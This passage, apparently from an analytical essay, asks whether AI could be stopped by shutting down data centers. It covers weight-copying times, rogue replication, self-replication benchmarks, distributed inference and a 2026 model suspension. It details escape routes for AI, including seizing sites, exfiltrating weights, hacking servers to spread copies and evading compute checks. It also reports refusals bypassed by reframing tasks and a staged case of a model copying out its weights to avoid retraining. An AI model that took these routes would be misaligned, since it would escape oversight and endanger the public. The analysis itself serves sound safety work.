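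OpenAI, using a different measure, reported that its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work in mid-August 2026. That is roughly one agent running around the clock for every researcher.

METR's threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents would fill about 66 of Colossus 2's 7,300 racks, which is less than 1% of the site but still a very large amount of hardware to hide. At 100 copies per rack, it would run about 6,600 copies, less than a quarter of the number of agents on Anthropic's platform. At Epoch AI's ratio of workers to chips, it would equal nearly 150,000 workers. The size of the workforce that 10,000 chips could run therefore depends mainly on which conversion one uses.

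The million copies in AI 2027's forecast would need 10,000 racks and 1,300 MW at the same rate, more than any single site had in November 2026. One site may eventually have enough. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta's planned Hyperion site would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, enough for nearly 2.5 million copies under the starting assumption. The number of copies would grow more slowly if developers used the extra computing for larger models.

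### The brain as a small computer

Critics of the data-center argument often note that the human brain runs on about 20 watts. They argue that if evolution could produce human intelligence that uses so little power, engineers could eventually build a dangerous AI that runs on a small computer.

Today's hardware uses far more power per copy than a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. A 130-kilowatt rack running 100 copies uses 1,300 watts per copy, as much as 65 brains. The gap is wider when measured by computation. Epoch AI estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a number it calls highly uncertain. It also estimates that OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day, allowing for chips typically reaching only 5% to 30% of their peak speed when running a model. At that rate, one H100 would perform about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.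 Matching a brain would take about four H100s, which draw around 2,900 watts, or 145 times the brain's power.

The brain shows that human-level intelligence doesn't physically require a building full of chips, so step 1 of the data-center argument describes current engineering, which can change. But improving today's models and chips may not be enough to match the brain's efficiency. The brain stores what it knows in the same connections that do the processing, whereas an accelerator spends much of its energy moving weights out of memory. The comparison also doesn't show how long closing the gap would take. A 65-fold gap would take about 12 years to close if the energy per copy halved every two years, but under four if it fell threefold a year.

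The comparison also provides little evidence about step 2. A brain's worth of computing gives an AI one person's worth of ability, and nobody has ever conquered a country alone. The comparison supports a warning about small hardware only if the AI has skills well beyond any person's or can run on a great many small machines.

Estimates based on the brain can also be too low. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by the brain's gives only about 100,000 workers, while Epoch AI's token count gave 7 million. Epoch AI calls this a 500-fold difference, but by its own figures it is about 70-fold. Either way, estimates of how many workers a data center can run depend heavily on the method.

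### Who gains as computing becomes more efficient

The reassuring reply is that defenders will have more and better copies because they own the largest data centers. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) examine when that is likely to be true. They start from the falling cost of training a model to a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

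They distinguish two effects of models getting cheaper to train. The access effect is that more people and organizations can afford a model of a given ability. The performance effect is that everyone can train a better model for the same money. Suppose a company spends a billion dollars on training, a smaller firm spends ten million and a hobbyist spends ten thousand. Some dangerous ability appears first in the billion-dollar model. The smaller firm's model gains it a few years later, and eventually the hobbyist's does too. By then the largest company's models have new abilities that nobody else's have.

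The access effect also applies to running a model. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that since 2023 the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, an attack that takes $1 million of AI work this year would take about $77,000 next year and $6,000 the year after. Defenders' costs fall just as fast, so they can keep their relative advantage.

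Pilz and colleagues think the largest chip owners may be able to use their lead for protection, for example by selling tools that detect attacks from weaker models. They add that the lead can last even when extra training stops producing much better models, since the owner of the most chips can still run more copies than an attacker, or faster ones. This is their best argument for the defenders, because it doesn't depend on having a better model.

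Having more computing power than the attackers helps a defender with problems that can be solved by searching harder. If a software company runs a hundred times as many copies of a model as the attackers, it will probably find most of the flaws in its programs first. The advantage helps much less where attacking is easier than defending. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an AI that predicts how proteins behave, which might not easily find a cure for a poison designed by a somewhat weaker model. A better model and a larger data center would both help, but perhaps not enough.

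Repeated attempts make the defenders' position worse. If each attack gets through with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of n attacks succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose defenders stop 99% of attacks. After 1,000 attempts, at least one has almost certainly succeeded. If better models and more copies let defenders stop 99.99%, the chance of at least one success is still about 10%. A bank can absorb a few successful frauds, but one release of an engineered virus could be catastrophic.

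Defenders also have limited time, about four months if open-weight models stay as far behind the frontier as they are now. A software company can write a fix in that time, though its customers may be slow to install it. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorization, and then had to reach billions of people. More copies of a model could speed up vaccine design but would do less to speed up trials and manufacturing.

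A more basic problem with applying Pilz and colleagues' model to takeover is that it assumes the largest owners control their own systems. If the rogue AI is itself the frontier model, the performance effect gives the AI the advantage. They acknowledge that advanced models might be hard to use for defense if they are hard to control, and that developers who slow down for safety may see their lead shrink. Their simple model also assumes that people can use only the AI models they train. But an AI that copied its own weights to another computer would keep the abilities its developer had paid for.

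Defenders might still have more copies even then. Epoch AI estimates that the memory that manufacturers ship through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. A rogue AI that controlled all of Colossus 2 would have perhaps 730,000 copies, so the rest of the world might run 45 to 230 times as many. But those chips belong to companies and governments that may not cooperate, and most of them would be busy with other work. If many of the defenders' copies were of the same model as the rogue ones, their owners would also have to consider whether those copies might help the rogue AI.

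### Why control of a site is valuable

Hidden servers would run far fewer copies of a model than a large site can. An eight-chip H200 server loaded with Large 4's 4-bit weights has room for about 11 copies, each working on a text of 100,000 tokens. Ten such servers would run 110 copies, while Colossus 2 would run 2.3 million with texts of the same length. The whole site would do more work in an hour than the ten hidden servers would do in two years.

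The strongest point in favor of step 2 is that an AI that needed to run many copies of itself would have to keep using big data centers, whose owners can cut it off. It would also struggle to use much of a data center's capacity unnoticed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, so few large blocks of chips sit idle, and customers would complain if their service slowed down.

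Critics answer that the same concentration gives an AI, or a person, a single valuable site to seize. The owner has already bought, powered and connected the 7,300 racks, so nobody would have to assemble them in secret. A few hours of control might be enough for an AI to find flaws in widely used software, plan its next steps and train a smaller version of itself. Agents that already have access to their developer's chips would be closest to that control.

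Smaller sites would be worth taking too. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. That would be about 77,000 H100-equivalents, which is nearly eight times METR's threshold and enough to run about 50,000 copies under the starting assumption.

The need for scale makes an AI depend on data centers, but it also makes control of a data center valuable. Guards, access rules and limits on how many chips one user can use therefore matter as much as the off switch. None of these measures would stop an AI that needed only a few copies to carry out a cyberattack or advise a head of state, since it would need only a server or a rack that its developer didn't control.

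## Whether an AI could run outside known data centers

To run on machines its developer doesn't control, an AI would have to get its weights out of the developer's network, gain access to suitable chips, and install and start the model on them. The new copy would then have to keep the machines running, by paying for them or using them illegally, without owners, internet providers or police noticing. Step 3 of the data-center argument holds if at least one of these tasks would reliably stop the AI.

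The developer of an open-weight model has already published the weights, so running it outside known data centers only requires getting hardware, installing the model and maintaining it. With a closed model, none of these steps can happen until the weights leave the developer's control.

An agent could also leave its model's weights behind and copy only its harness, the program that gives the model its instructions and tools. The harness is tiny, so the agent could run it on any cheap rented computer and keep buying the model's output from the developer like an ordinary customer. People in online debates about AI safety treat this as separate from copying the weights and less dangerous, because the model still runs in the developer's data center and the developer can stop the agent by closing its account, which wouldn't stop an agent that had copied the weights. The developer would first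 have to identify that account among millions.

### How long the weights take to copy

Copying time depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection. Engineers measure files in bytes and connections in bits, and a byte is eight bits, so

seconds = gigabytes × 8 ÷ gigabits per second

Transferring a terabyte takes about 2.2 hours on a fast office connection (1 gigabit a second) and more than nine days on a slow home connection (10 megabits a second).

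| File | 1 gigabit/s | 100 megabits/s | 10 megabits/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 35 billion parameters, 4 bits (18 GB) | 2.4 minutes | 24 minutes | 4 hours |
| Mistral Large 4, official 4-bit file (610 GB) | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 5.6 days |
| One terabyte | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 9.3 days |
| Kimi K3, 8 bits (2,800 GB) | 6.2 hours | 2.6 days | 26 days |

A developer can therefore gain time by limiting how fast data leaves its buildings. In the earlier illustration, people needed 25.5 hours to detect a danger, decide what to do and shut the system down. For a terabyte to take longer than that to copy, the developer would have to keep outgoing traffic below about 87 megabits a second from wherever the weights are stored. If the AI first compressed the weights to half the size, the developer would have to halve that limit.

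Limits like this are practical because language models send out very little data for the work they do. At about four bytes of text per token, a rack producing 69,000 tokens a second sends out roughly 2.2 megabits a second, and would take six weeks to send a terabyte. But the 7,300 racks of a site like Colossus 2 would together send about 16 gigabits of text a second, or a terabyte every eight minutes. A stolen one-terabyte copy of the weights that took up 1% of the site's traffic would be out in 14 hours. So the limit has to sit close to the stored weights and cover every route out of that part of the network.

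Security also has to cover people, because a terabyte fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. An employee could carry one out of the building for a foreign government, or because an AI had persuaded them to, and the speed of the network would not matter. Slow copying therefore protects well against an AI acting alone over a network that its developer watches, but poorly against theft with human help.

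### Getting hold of the chips

METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication considers what could happen after a model's weights are stolen, leaked or published. In this scenario, agents running on those weights earn money, legally or not, spend it on more computing power, and spread across enough places that the authorities can't easily find and shut them all down. METR found no decisive barrier that would stop such a population from growing large, but several obstacles that can each be overcome can still stop most attempts when combined.

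Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, put the price of renting two H100s from a cloud company at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, an eight-chip server costs between $14,000 and $23,000 a month, which a small business could afford. Renting 10,000 chips, METR's threshold, would cost $220 million to $350 million a year. A customer spending that much would normally be identifiable, with an office and a bank that checks its transactions.

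Much of the public argument about whether an AI could run outside known data centers began with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's 2024 essay, *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*. The essay called for a non-proliferation treaty and warned that a point of no return was approaching. Its main test is whether an agent can reliably earn enough to pay for its own copies. If a chip rents for a dollar an hour, the agent would have to earn at least that much.

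In the online debate that followed, the sceptics thought that crime by rogue agents would be hard to prevent, but that it would be fairly easy to stop the agents from paying for computing with money they had earned or stolen. They also expected rogue agents to operate at the edges of society, under constant pressure from people trying to find them, and to become more visible the more work they did. To stay relevant, the agents would have to improve as fast as the leading developers with a tiny fraction of the computing power. One sceptic added that a world able to agree on slowing AI development could surely also agree on throttling rogue agents.

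Their opponents answered that blocking the purchase would mean controlling the sale and rental of every eight-chip server. One participant had rented three such servers the week before without showing any identification. Many chips already sit untracked in gaming computers and small server rooms. If some countries tightened their rules, others might keep theirs loose to attract business. A small installation could run in an ordinary office. If the agents worked in dozens or hundreds of separate groups, each with its own security, investigators would face the same problem they have with hacker networks and insurgencies, which rarely disappear completely even under heavy pressure.

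The two sides disagreed less than it seemed. The participant who made the longest case against blocking said that rogue AIs probably couldn't get 5% of the world's chips or compete with a well-funded company, and that the skills needed to survive wouldn't be enough for a takeover. This participant claimed only that AIs of about human ability might be difficult to shut down entirely. Another participant guessed that capable AIs loose in the world might make a serious attempt to slow AI development 20% less likely to work.

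A rogue agent would also struggle to grow by selling its work, because competition among companies that run AI agents legally should push the price of that work down toward the cost of the chips. If the agent rented chips at the market price, it would earn only enough to keep running. But an agent on stolen machines doesn't pay for chips, while the people defending those machines have to pay to protect them. The danger therefore comes mostly from agents that rely on theft or fraud.

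Proposals to check who rents computing power have mostly not been aimed at AIs running outside known data centers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that cloud companies identify their customers as banks do, but only customers above a threshold chosen to catch people training frontier models. It did not cover the computing used to run finished models. Any threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers would also exempt someone renting ten servers.

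*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, by Heim and Egan, makes a better case for controlling access to chips through cloud rental. A cloud company already measures each customer's usage for billing and can cut a customer off at any moment, which nobody can do to a chip that has been sold. The customer checks the paper proposes would have built on a US executive order that Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Even with strong rules, the cloud company would need a reason to suspect a customer who paid on time.

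The sceptics are probably right about a large rogue workforce, which would need enough money and hardware to attract attention, but their opponents are probably right about a handful of copies. METR has since looked more at the developers' own computers. Its *Progress Report* (2025) set the aim of assessing near-term loss-of-control risk across the industry. A 2026 METR report, discussed in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, examined whether AI agents could already start rogue deployments inside the companies that build them. Those agents would not have to move the weights or find chips.

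### Tests of the separate skills

AISI's RepliBench benchmark (2025) divides self-replication into four groups of skills: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy on it, and keeping the copy running. The tasks are simplified versions of real ones, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require or buying computing power from a cloud company. In the original study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 sets of tasks, but it had ten tries at each task. With ten tries, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

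AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows 11 of the 20 sets over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models had passed 60%. The leading models were good at getting money and computing power but much weaker at installing themselves on computers and staying there.

Average scores on separate tasks can overstate a model's ability to escape, because a real escape requires completing every step in order. If a model had a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. It would also have to do so unnoticed, which RepliBench doesn't test as a whole. AISI judged that the models it had tested, released up to October 2025, were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), also breaks replication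 into parts, with five tasks and a combined score.

### Tests of the whole sequence

Earlier experiments had shown that a model can copy itself to a machine it already has access to. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research cite one by Pan and colleagues (2025), in which a model with 32 billion parameters succeeded 70% of the time. Air and colleagues' experiment also required the agent to break into the machine. They gave the agent one instruction and the network address of a server that had suitable chips and ran a deliberately flawed web application. The agent had to find the flaw, take control of the server, copy a model and its harness across, and start the copy. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered questions.

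The Qwen models copied their own weights. The closed models couldn't, because the agent reached them over the internet and had no access to their weight files. They instead copied Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model whose weights take up about 119 GB.

| Model doing the work | Released | Runs in which it refused | Working copy, refusals excluded | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
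| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 14% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10% | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 56% | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | — | 62% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | — | 19% | 33% | 27% |

Each percentage with refusals excluded rests on 36 to 48 runs, so the margins of error are wide, but the jump from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is too large to be chance. Opus 4 took control of the server in all of its runs, and Opus 4.5 did so in every run it didn't refuse. Their failures came afterwards, while moving the weights or getting the model to answer, which fits AISI's finding about the later stages. Opus 4.6 had largely overcome these problems.

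The refusals are a weak safeguard. Rewording the task as a hacking competition or a safety evaluation got past many of the Qwen models' refusals, and anyone with an open model's weights can train it not to refuse.

The team then tested whether a copy could make further copies. In one trial, they rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with a single 80 GB chip, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian one. It broke into the American machine and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next copy did it to the Indian one. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. In a larger set of runs with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The machines had different flaws, so the fall doesn't prove that later copies were worse.

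A population of copies grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody shuts it down:

success rate × attempts before shutdown > 1

At a success rate of 6%, a copy needs 17 attempts, while at 81%, two are enough. Air and colleagues found that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so if failed attempts took as long, a copy would have to survive for 8.5 to 17 hours at the 6% rate. They compare this with a figure from the security company Mandiant, which put the median time for a business to detect an intrusion at 10 days. A copy would probably be detected sooner than that, because a server with expensive AI chips is usually in use, and its owner would notice if a stranger's model filled its memory.

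### How far the tests are from real conditions

The machines in the Palisade experiments were much easier to break into than most real ones. Each application had one simple flaw, there was no firewall or intrusion detection, and the application contained login details for the whole server, which is rare in practice. The agents were also given a machine to attack. In the real world they would have to search the internet for servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable chips. Air and colleagues think this search, which they didn't test, would be the main obstacle.

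Each copy of a small Qwen model needs a single 80 GB chip. Each copy of Mistral Large 4 needs about four B200s, and far fewer owners have those connected to the internet with poor protection. The tests are therefore most informative about models well below the frontier. They show that an open model small enough for one chip can spread between poorly protected servers, and that a strong closed model can carry out the copying. They don't show a frontier model copying out its own weights, which would require getting past the security of the company that holds them.

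Some differences between the test and real conditions would help the agent. The team used ordinary harnesses and trained no model for the task, so better preparation would probably raise the success rates. A person who released such an agent on purpose could also give it a list of targets. Signs that might reveal the agent, such as large file transfers and a new model running on a server, are common at companies that work with AI, and the agents used different transfer methods in different runs.

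The evidence on whether a model would try to run outside known data centers is limited to staged situations. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents about plans to retrain it to obey harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without those documents.

The two largest American developers have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally treated the ability to replicate autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI moved it to a category that doesn't hold up a model's release. One defense of such changes, common in online debates, is that evaluators first chose replication as a convenient measure of dangerous ability in general and never meant it as the main threat, though this was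 easier to accept when models failed the tests.

### Running one model over the internet

An AI that couldn't find a server with enough chips might spread one model over many ordinary computers. One way of dividing the work needs extremely fast links between the chips, but another doesn't. People who trust the data-center argument often say that spreading a large model like this is impossible because they assume it always needs such links.

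A model processes each token in a series of layers. In a data center, engineers usually divide each layer among several chips, which exchange results. If the chips instead exchanged results over the internet, with each exchange taking 0.05 seconds, a model with 60 layers and two exchanges per layer would take six seconds to process one token.

The alternative is to give each computer a run of consecutive layers. The first computer finishes its share and passes the intermediate result to the second, and so on down the line. For a large model that result is about 8,000 numbers of two bytes each, or 16 KB per token at every split. A home connection can carry that easily. The delay at each hop is the real limit:

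tokens per second for one stream = 1 ÷ (number of hops × delay per hop)

If each token requires ten hops between computers at 50 milliseconds each, the hops take half a second, so one stream of text can't exceed two tokens a second even if the computation is instant. An Apple desktop running a compressed Large 4 produced about 15 tokens a second.

At two tokens a second, a copy would write about 173,000 tokens a day. If it used as many tokens as GPT-5 did on METR's software tasks, it would need between 14 hours and six days to do work that takes a person an hour. Reading would be faster, since the computers can process a long text in large blocks. For a text of 100,000 tokens, they would have to send about 1.6 GB at each point where the model is split between them, which takes a little over two minutes at 100 megabits a second.

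While one copy's token is in transit, the computers can work on tokens for other copies, so a hundred copies sharing the same chain of computers could together produce up to 200 tokens a second if the chips and memory allowed it. This helps with work that divides into many independent pieces, such as sending fraudulent messages, but does little to speed up long reasoning in which each step depends on the one before.

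In an early demonstration in 2022, the Petals project ran BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on volunteers' own graphics cards. Each volunteer ran some of the model's layers, and the software passed the intermediate results between them over the internet, producing about one token a second. The project was meant to give researchers without expensive hardware access to a large model. The volunteers knew what their machines were doing, whereas an AI using machines without permission would have to hide from every owner in the chain.

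A chain of home computers is also fragile. The official 4-bit file of Large 4 would fill at least 20 gaming cards with 32 GB each. With one card in each computer, and each computer online 95% of the time independently of the others, all 20 would be online at once only 36% of the time. The chain would therefore need many spare machines, and each spare adds another owner who might notice. Passing data through 20 computers would also slow the model to one token a second.

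Splitting a model across a few proper servers works much better. Participants in the debate about blocking computing power considered a ten-terabyte model, more than three times the size of Kimi K3 at 8 bits, split across 20 servers of eight H100s each. They estimated that with ordinary data-center links of one gigabyte a second, the servers could run at 20% to 25% of full speed, and they called the result borderline. The servers would not need to be in the same rack, or necessarily in the same building, so a rogue deployment could rent them in small lots.

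A large model can run outside a data center, though only slowly on ordinary home computers. A copy limited to one or two tokens a second could hardly outpace defenders with whole data centers, but it could survive for a long time doing work that isn't urgent, including searching for a better server.

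## Serving one model from many sites and clouds

Step 4 of the data-center argument is that the sites running a frontier model are few and known. For models sold in 2026, "few" is hard to defend, because developers and cloud companies run the same weights in many places at once and their software moves work between those places automatically. But a handful of companies control the accounts and software. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its newest models from customers worldwide in a single evening, without anyone having to cut the power to a building.

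### From a user's request to an accelerator

Suppose an engineer's employer buys access to Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, through Amazon Bedrock. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses Bedrock to sell access to AI models. When the engineer asks Fable 5 to check some code, her program sends the text to an AWS internet address along with a digital key that identifies her employer's account. Bedrock checks the key and the account's permission to use the model, then chooses where to run the request.

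AWS groups its data centers into Regions, each a cluster of buildings in one area such as Northern Virginia or Frankfurt. According to AWS's *Regional availability*, a customer can keep every request inside one Region, let Bedrock pick a Region within a larger area such as the European Union, or let it pick any commercial Region in the world. AWS recommends the global setting to customers who have no legal reason to restrict where their requests are processed.

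Accelerators in the chosen Region already hold the weights in memory, since reading a terabyte from storage for every request would take too long. They produce the reply, and Bedrock sends it back over Amazon's own network. Logs and other stored data stay in the Region where the request began, even when another Region does the computing, according to an AWS article republished by HKU SPACE, the University of Hong Kong's school of continuing education.

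For this to work, AWS has to hold a copy of the weights in every Region that might receive the request. AWS's *Data protection* describes one "Model Deployment Account" for each model provider in each Region. Amazon's staff own and run these accounts, and the providers have no access to them. Anthropic therefore can't remove its own model from AWS without asking Amazon to do it. Amazon also guards the accounts, each of which is another place from which someone might steal the weights.

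Anthropic also sells directly to customers, and its service works similarly. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, the default setting is "global", which allows a request to run in any available geography.

### Where Claude and GPT run

The Regions that offer a model change quickly. For *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a developer at Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, queried AWS's own listing. On June 10, the day after the model's release, the listing showed Fable 5 in Northern Virginia and Stockholm. On July 1 it showed Northern Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Ireland and Tokyo. An official still relying on the first list would have missed four Regions and wrongly included Stockholm.

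Such lists also mix up the places where customers can call a model with the places where it runs. In mid-2026, AWS let customers call Nova 2 Lite, one of Amazon's own models, from 26 Regions, including Calgary, Tel Aviv and Jakarta. It did not offer to keep the processing in the customer's own Region in any of the 26. Some of those Regions may therefore hold no copy of the model.

Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent of Bedrock. OpenAI offers its models through ChatGPT, its own developer service, Microsoft's cloud and, since 2026, AWS. A request to GPT-5.6 can go to any commercial Region where AWS has deployed the model, depending on which has capacity at that moment, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock*, another republished AWS article.

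A few models run in AWS GovCloud, a set of isolated Regions for American public agencies. AWS also shows agencies how to connect GovCloud applications to models in its standard Regions, so a government system can depend on an ordinary commercial site. Anthropic has a separate product called Claude for Government. Google sells a version of its cloud that runs Gemini models on machines in a customer's own building, without an internet connection if the customer prefers.

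None of these companies publishes how many copies it runs, which buildings hold them, or how many accelerators each model uses. AWS names Regions, but a Region contains many buildings. The private installations are the least visible, because neither the seller nor the customer has much reason to announce them. The companies know where the sites are, but a government that wanted a full list would have to ask each company and keep asking as the list changed.

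### Why companies spread a model out

Companies serve one model from many sites mainly to meet demand for computing. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) told customers that quotas or busy periods could restrict their requests, and that using several Regions would help with sudden bursts of traffic. The article on GPT-5.6 calls routing between Regions "primarily a capacity mechanism." When nearly every accelerator is busy, a company can serve more customers in California by using chips that are idle at four in the morning in Ireland.

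Data-location laws also encourage developers to serve a model from many sites. Some hospitals, banks and public bodies must keep personal data within one country or region, so a developer that wants their business needs working copies of the model there. Customers who must prove where processing happens can restrict it to one location. HKU SPACE's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* explains how to keep Anthropic's coding agent within one Region, which takes some effort because Bedrock's standard settings send requests across Regions. Anthropic also offers some business customers a setting that keeps processing inside the United States.

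Network delay is a weaker reason to serve a model near its users than people often assume. Light in a fiber-optic cable travels about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a signal needs at least 0.16 seconds to go from Sydney to Northern Virginia and back. In the Classmethod test, Fable 5 took about 2.5 seconds to return one sentence, so moving the model to Sydney would have saved an Australian user about 6% of that time. Delay matters more for voice assistants and for agents that make hundreds of short requests in a row.

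The last reason is outages. A company that sells a model to hospitals and banks can't let one broken cooling system take it offline, so it keeps copies at other sites that can handle its requests.

### Training sites and serving sites

Training a frontier model needs an enormous site because the chips work on one task, and every group of chips has to combine its results with the others' after each small step before the next can begin. Developers therefore put as many chips as they can on one campus, or on a few campuses with very fast links between them. The trained model can be served from racks on different continents, because one server or rack can answer a customer without exchanging anything with the others.

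Andy Masley's count of perhaps a dozen training campuses is therefore a poor guide to how many places could serve a model. If a leading model needs between one eight-chip server and one 72-chip rack to run, as the sizes of open-weight models suggest, almost any modern commercial data center could run one. A building with 10 megawatts of IT power, an ordinary size, could power about 77 of Nvidia's 130-kilowatt racks. Even a rack nearly filled by one model can run several copies of it, because the copies share one set of weights. At the earlier estimates of 12 copies per rack for a model that large and 100 for a smaller one, the building could run between about 900 and 7,700 copies. Its racks would also have slightly more computing power than METR's threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents.

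Older buildings often can't remove heat from such dense racks, though operators can spread the same chips over more floor space. A building that can serve a frontier model becomes a serving site only when someone puts the weights there. For a closed model, that would be the developer, one of its cloud partners or a thief.

### When one site fails

Failover is the automatic transfer of work from a failed site to those still running. Routing software sends test messages to each site, and when one stops answering, the software sends new requests to the others. A task already under way can usually continue too, because an agent's harness normally keeps the record of the task outside the accelerators and can resend the whole text to another Region.

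Suppose a model runs on n equal sites, each using a share u of its capacity, and k of them close. If the software shares the work evenly, the load on each remaining site is

u × n ÷ (n − k)

If a model runs at five sites, each at 70% of capacity, closing one raises the load on the other four to 88%, and users notice nothing. Closing two raises the load to 117%, so the remaining three can't keep up, but they still answer about six out of seven requests. Stopping the model by closing sites would mean closing all five, plus every site where another company hosts it.

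Past outages show how much a service's ability to keep running depends on preparation. On October 20, 2025, a software fault in AWS's Northern Virginia Region deleted the internet address of a database that many other AWS services rely on. Full recovery took about 15 hours. Services that depended on that Region, including Snapchat, Signal, the game Fortnite and Amazon's Ring doorbells, failed or worked badly for part of that time, as the data-center argument implies.

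But some functions also failed outside Virginia, including changes to account permissions, because AWS ran part of its worldwide control system from there. Changing permissions is one way to withdraw a model. If officials began by cutting power to the building that housed the control system, they could make it harder to switch off the model's copies elsewhere.

A fault in shared software can stop a model that would keep running if one site closed. On June 23, 2026, several Claude models stopped responding for close to an hour, and 9to5Google (2026) reported that the failure hit the Claude website, Anthropic's coding agent and its developer service at once. Anthropic hadn't explained the cause at the time, but spreading the models over many buildings did not prevent the outage for those users. Claude for Government kept working, which suggests that it runs on at least partly separate systems.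 An operator who wanted to withdraw Claude completely might therefore need to give more than one order.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Eleven days before that outage, Anthropic had deliberately withdrawn two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It had sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against its use for hacking, and had given Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organizations for defending computer systems.

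Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials urged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, retelling a Politico report, says the White House spent much of the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

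When that failed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls, the rules on which foreigners may receive American technology, to bar every foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it cut off everyone.

| Date and time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
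| June 11 | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| June 12, around noon | Officials first contact Anthropic's chief executive, by one account |
| June 12, 5:21 pm | The order reaches Anthropic |
| June 12, 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| June 12, 9:26 pm | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all Regions |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
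| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Access to Fable 5 returns |

The 5:21 pm time comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The evening times come from copies of the two companies' notices on the monitoring sites IsDown and Pingoru. Anthropic announced the suspension about three and a half hours after the order arrived, and the AWS notice followed about 35 minutes later. Neither notice gives the exact time the last request stopped. Part of the delay was presumably for legal advice, so the technical step may have taken much less time.

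Anthropic complied with the order but disputed the reason for it. On June 30, 18 days after the order, it published *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which reported that several weaker models, including an open-weight one, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

This episode matters for step 4 because few organizations had to act. One letter to Anthropic was enough to stop sales of Fable 5 on Anthropic's own service and on three of the world's largest clouds. Every customer request must pass a key check and a permission check before it reaches an accelerator, so changing the permission stops requests in every Region. On this view, the number of buildings matters much less than the number of organizations that can run the model. About four could run Fable 5, all of them American companies that obey US orders.

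The case is weaker evidence about a dangerous AI than about a commercial product, because nobody resisted the order. Fable 5 had not copied itself anywhere or interfered with Anthropic's systems, and Amazon did what Anthropic asked. The order, as Anthropic described it, covered access to the models and did not require anyone to delete the weights, which is partly why service could resume so soon. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models, but not its American ones. Cutting off customers does not stop the copies a developer runs for itself, which are the ones with access to its code and chips.

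Three and a half hours may also be too long. Copying a terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes 2.2 hours, so an AI that had an open route out of the network when the order arrived could have finished copying its weights before the public notice went up. The delay would not have mattered if the AI had no such route.

### Models that no developer can withdraw

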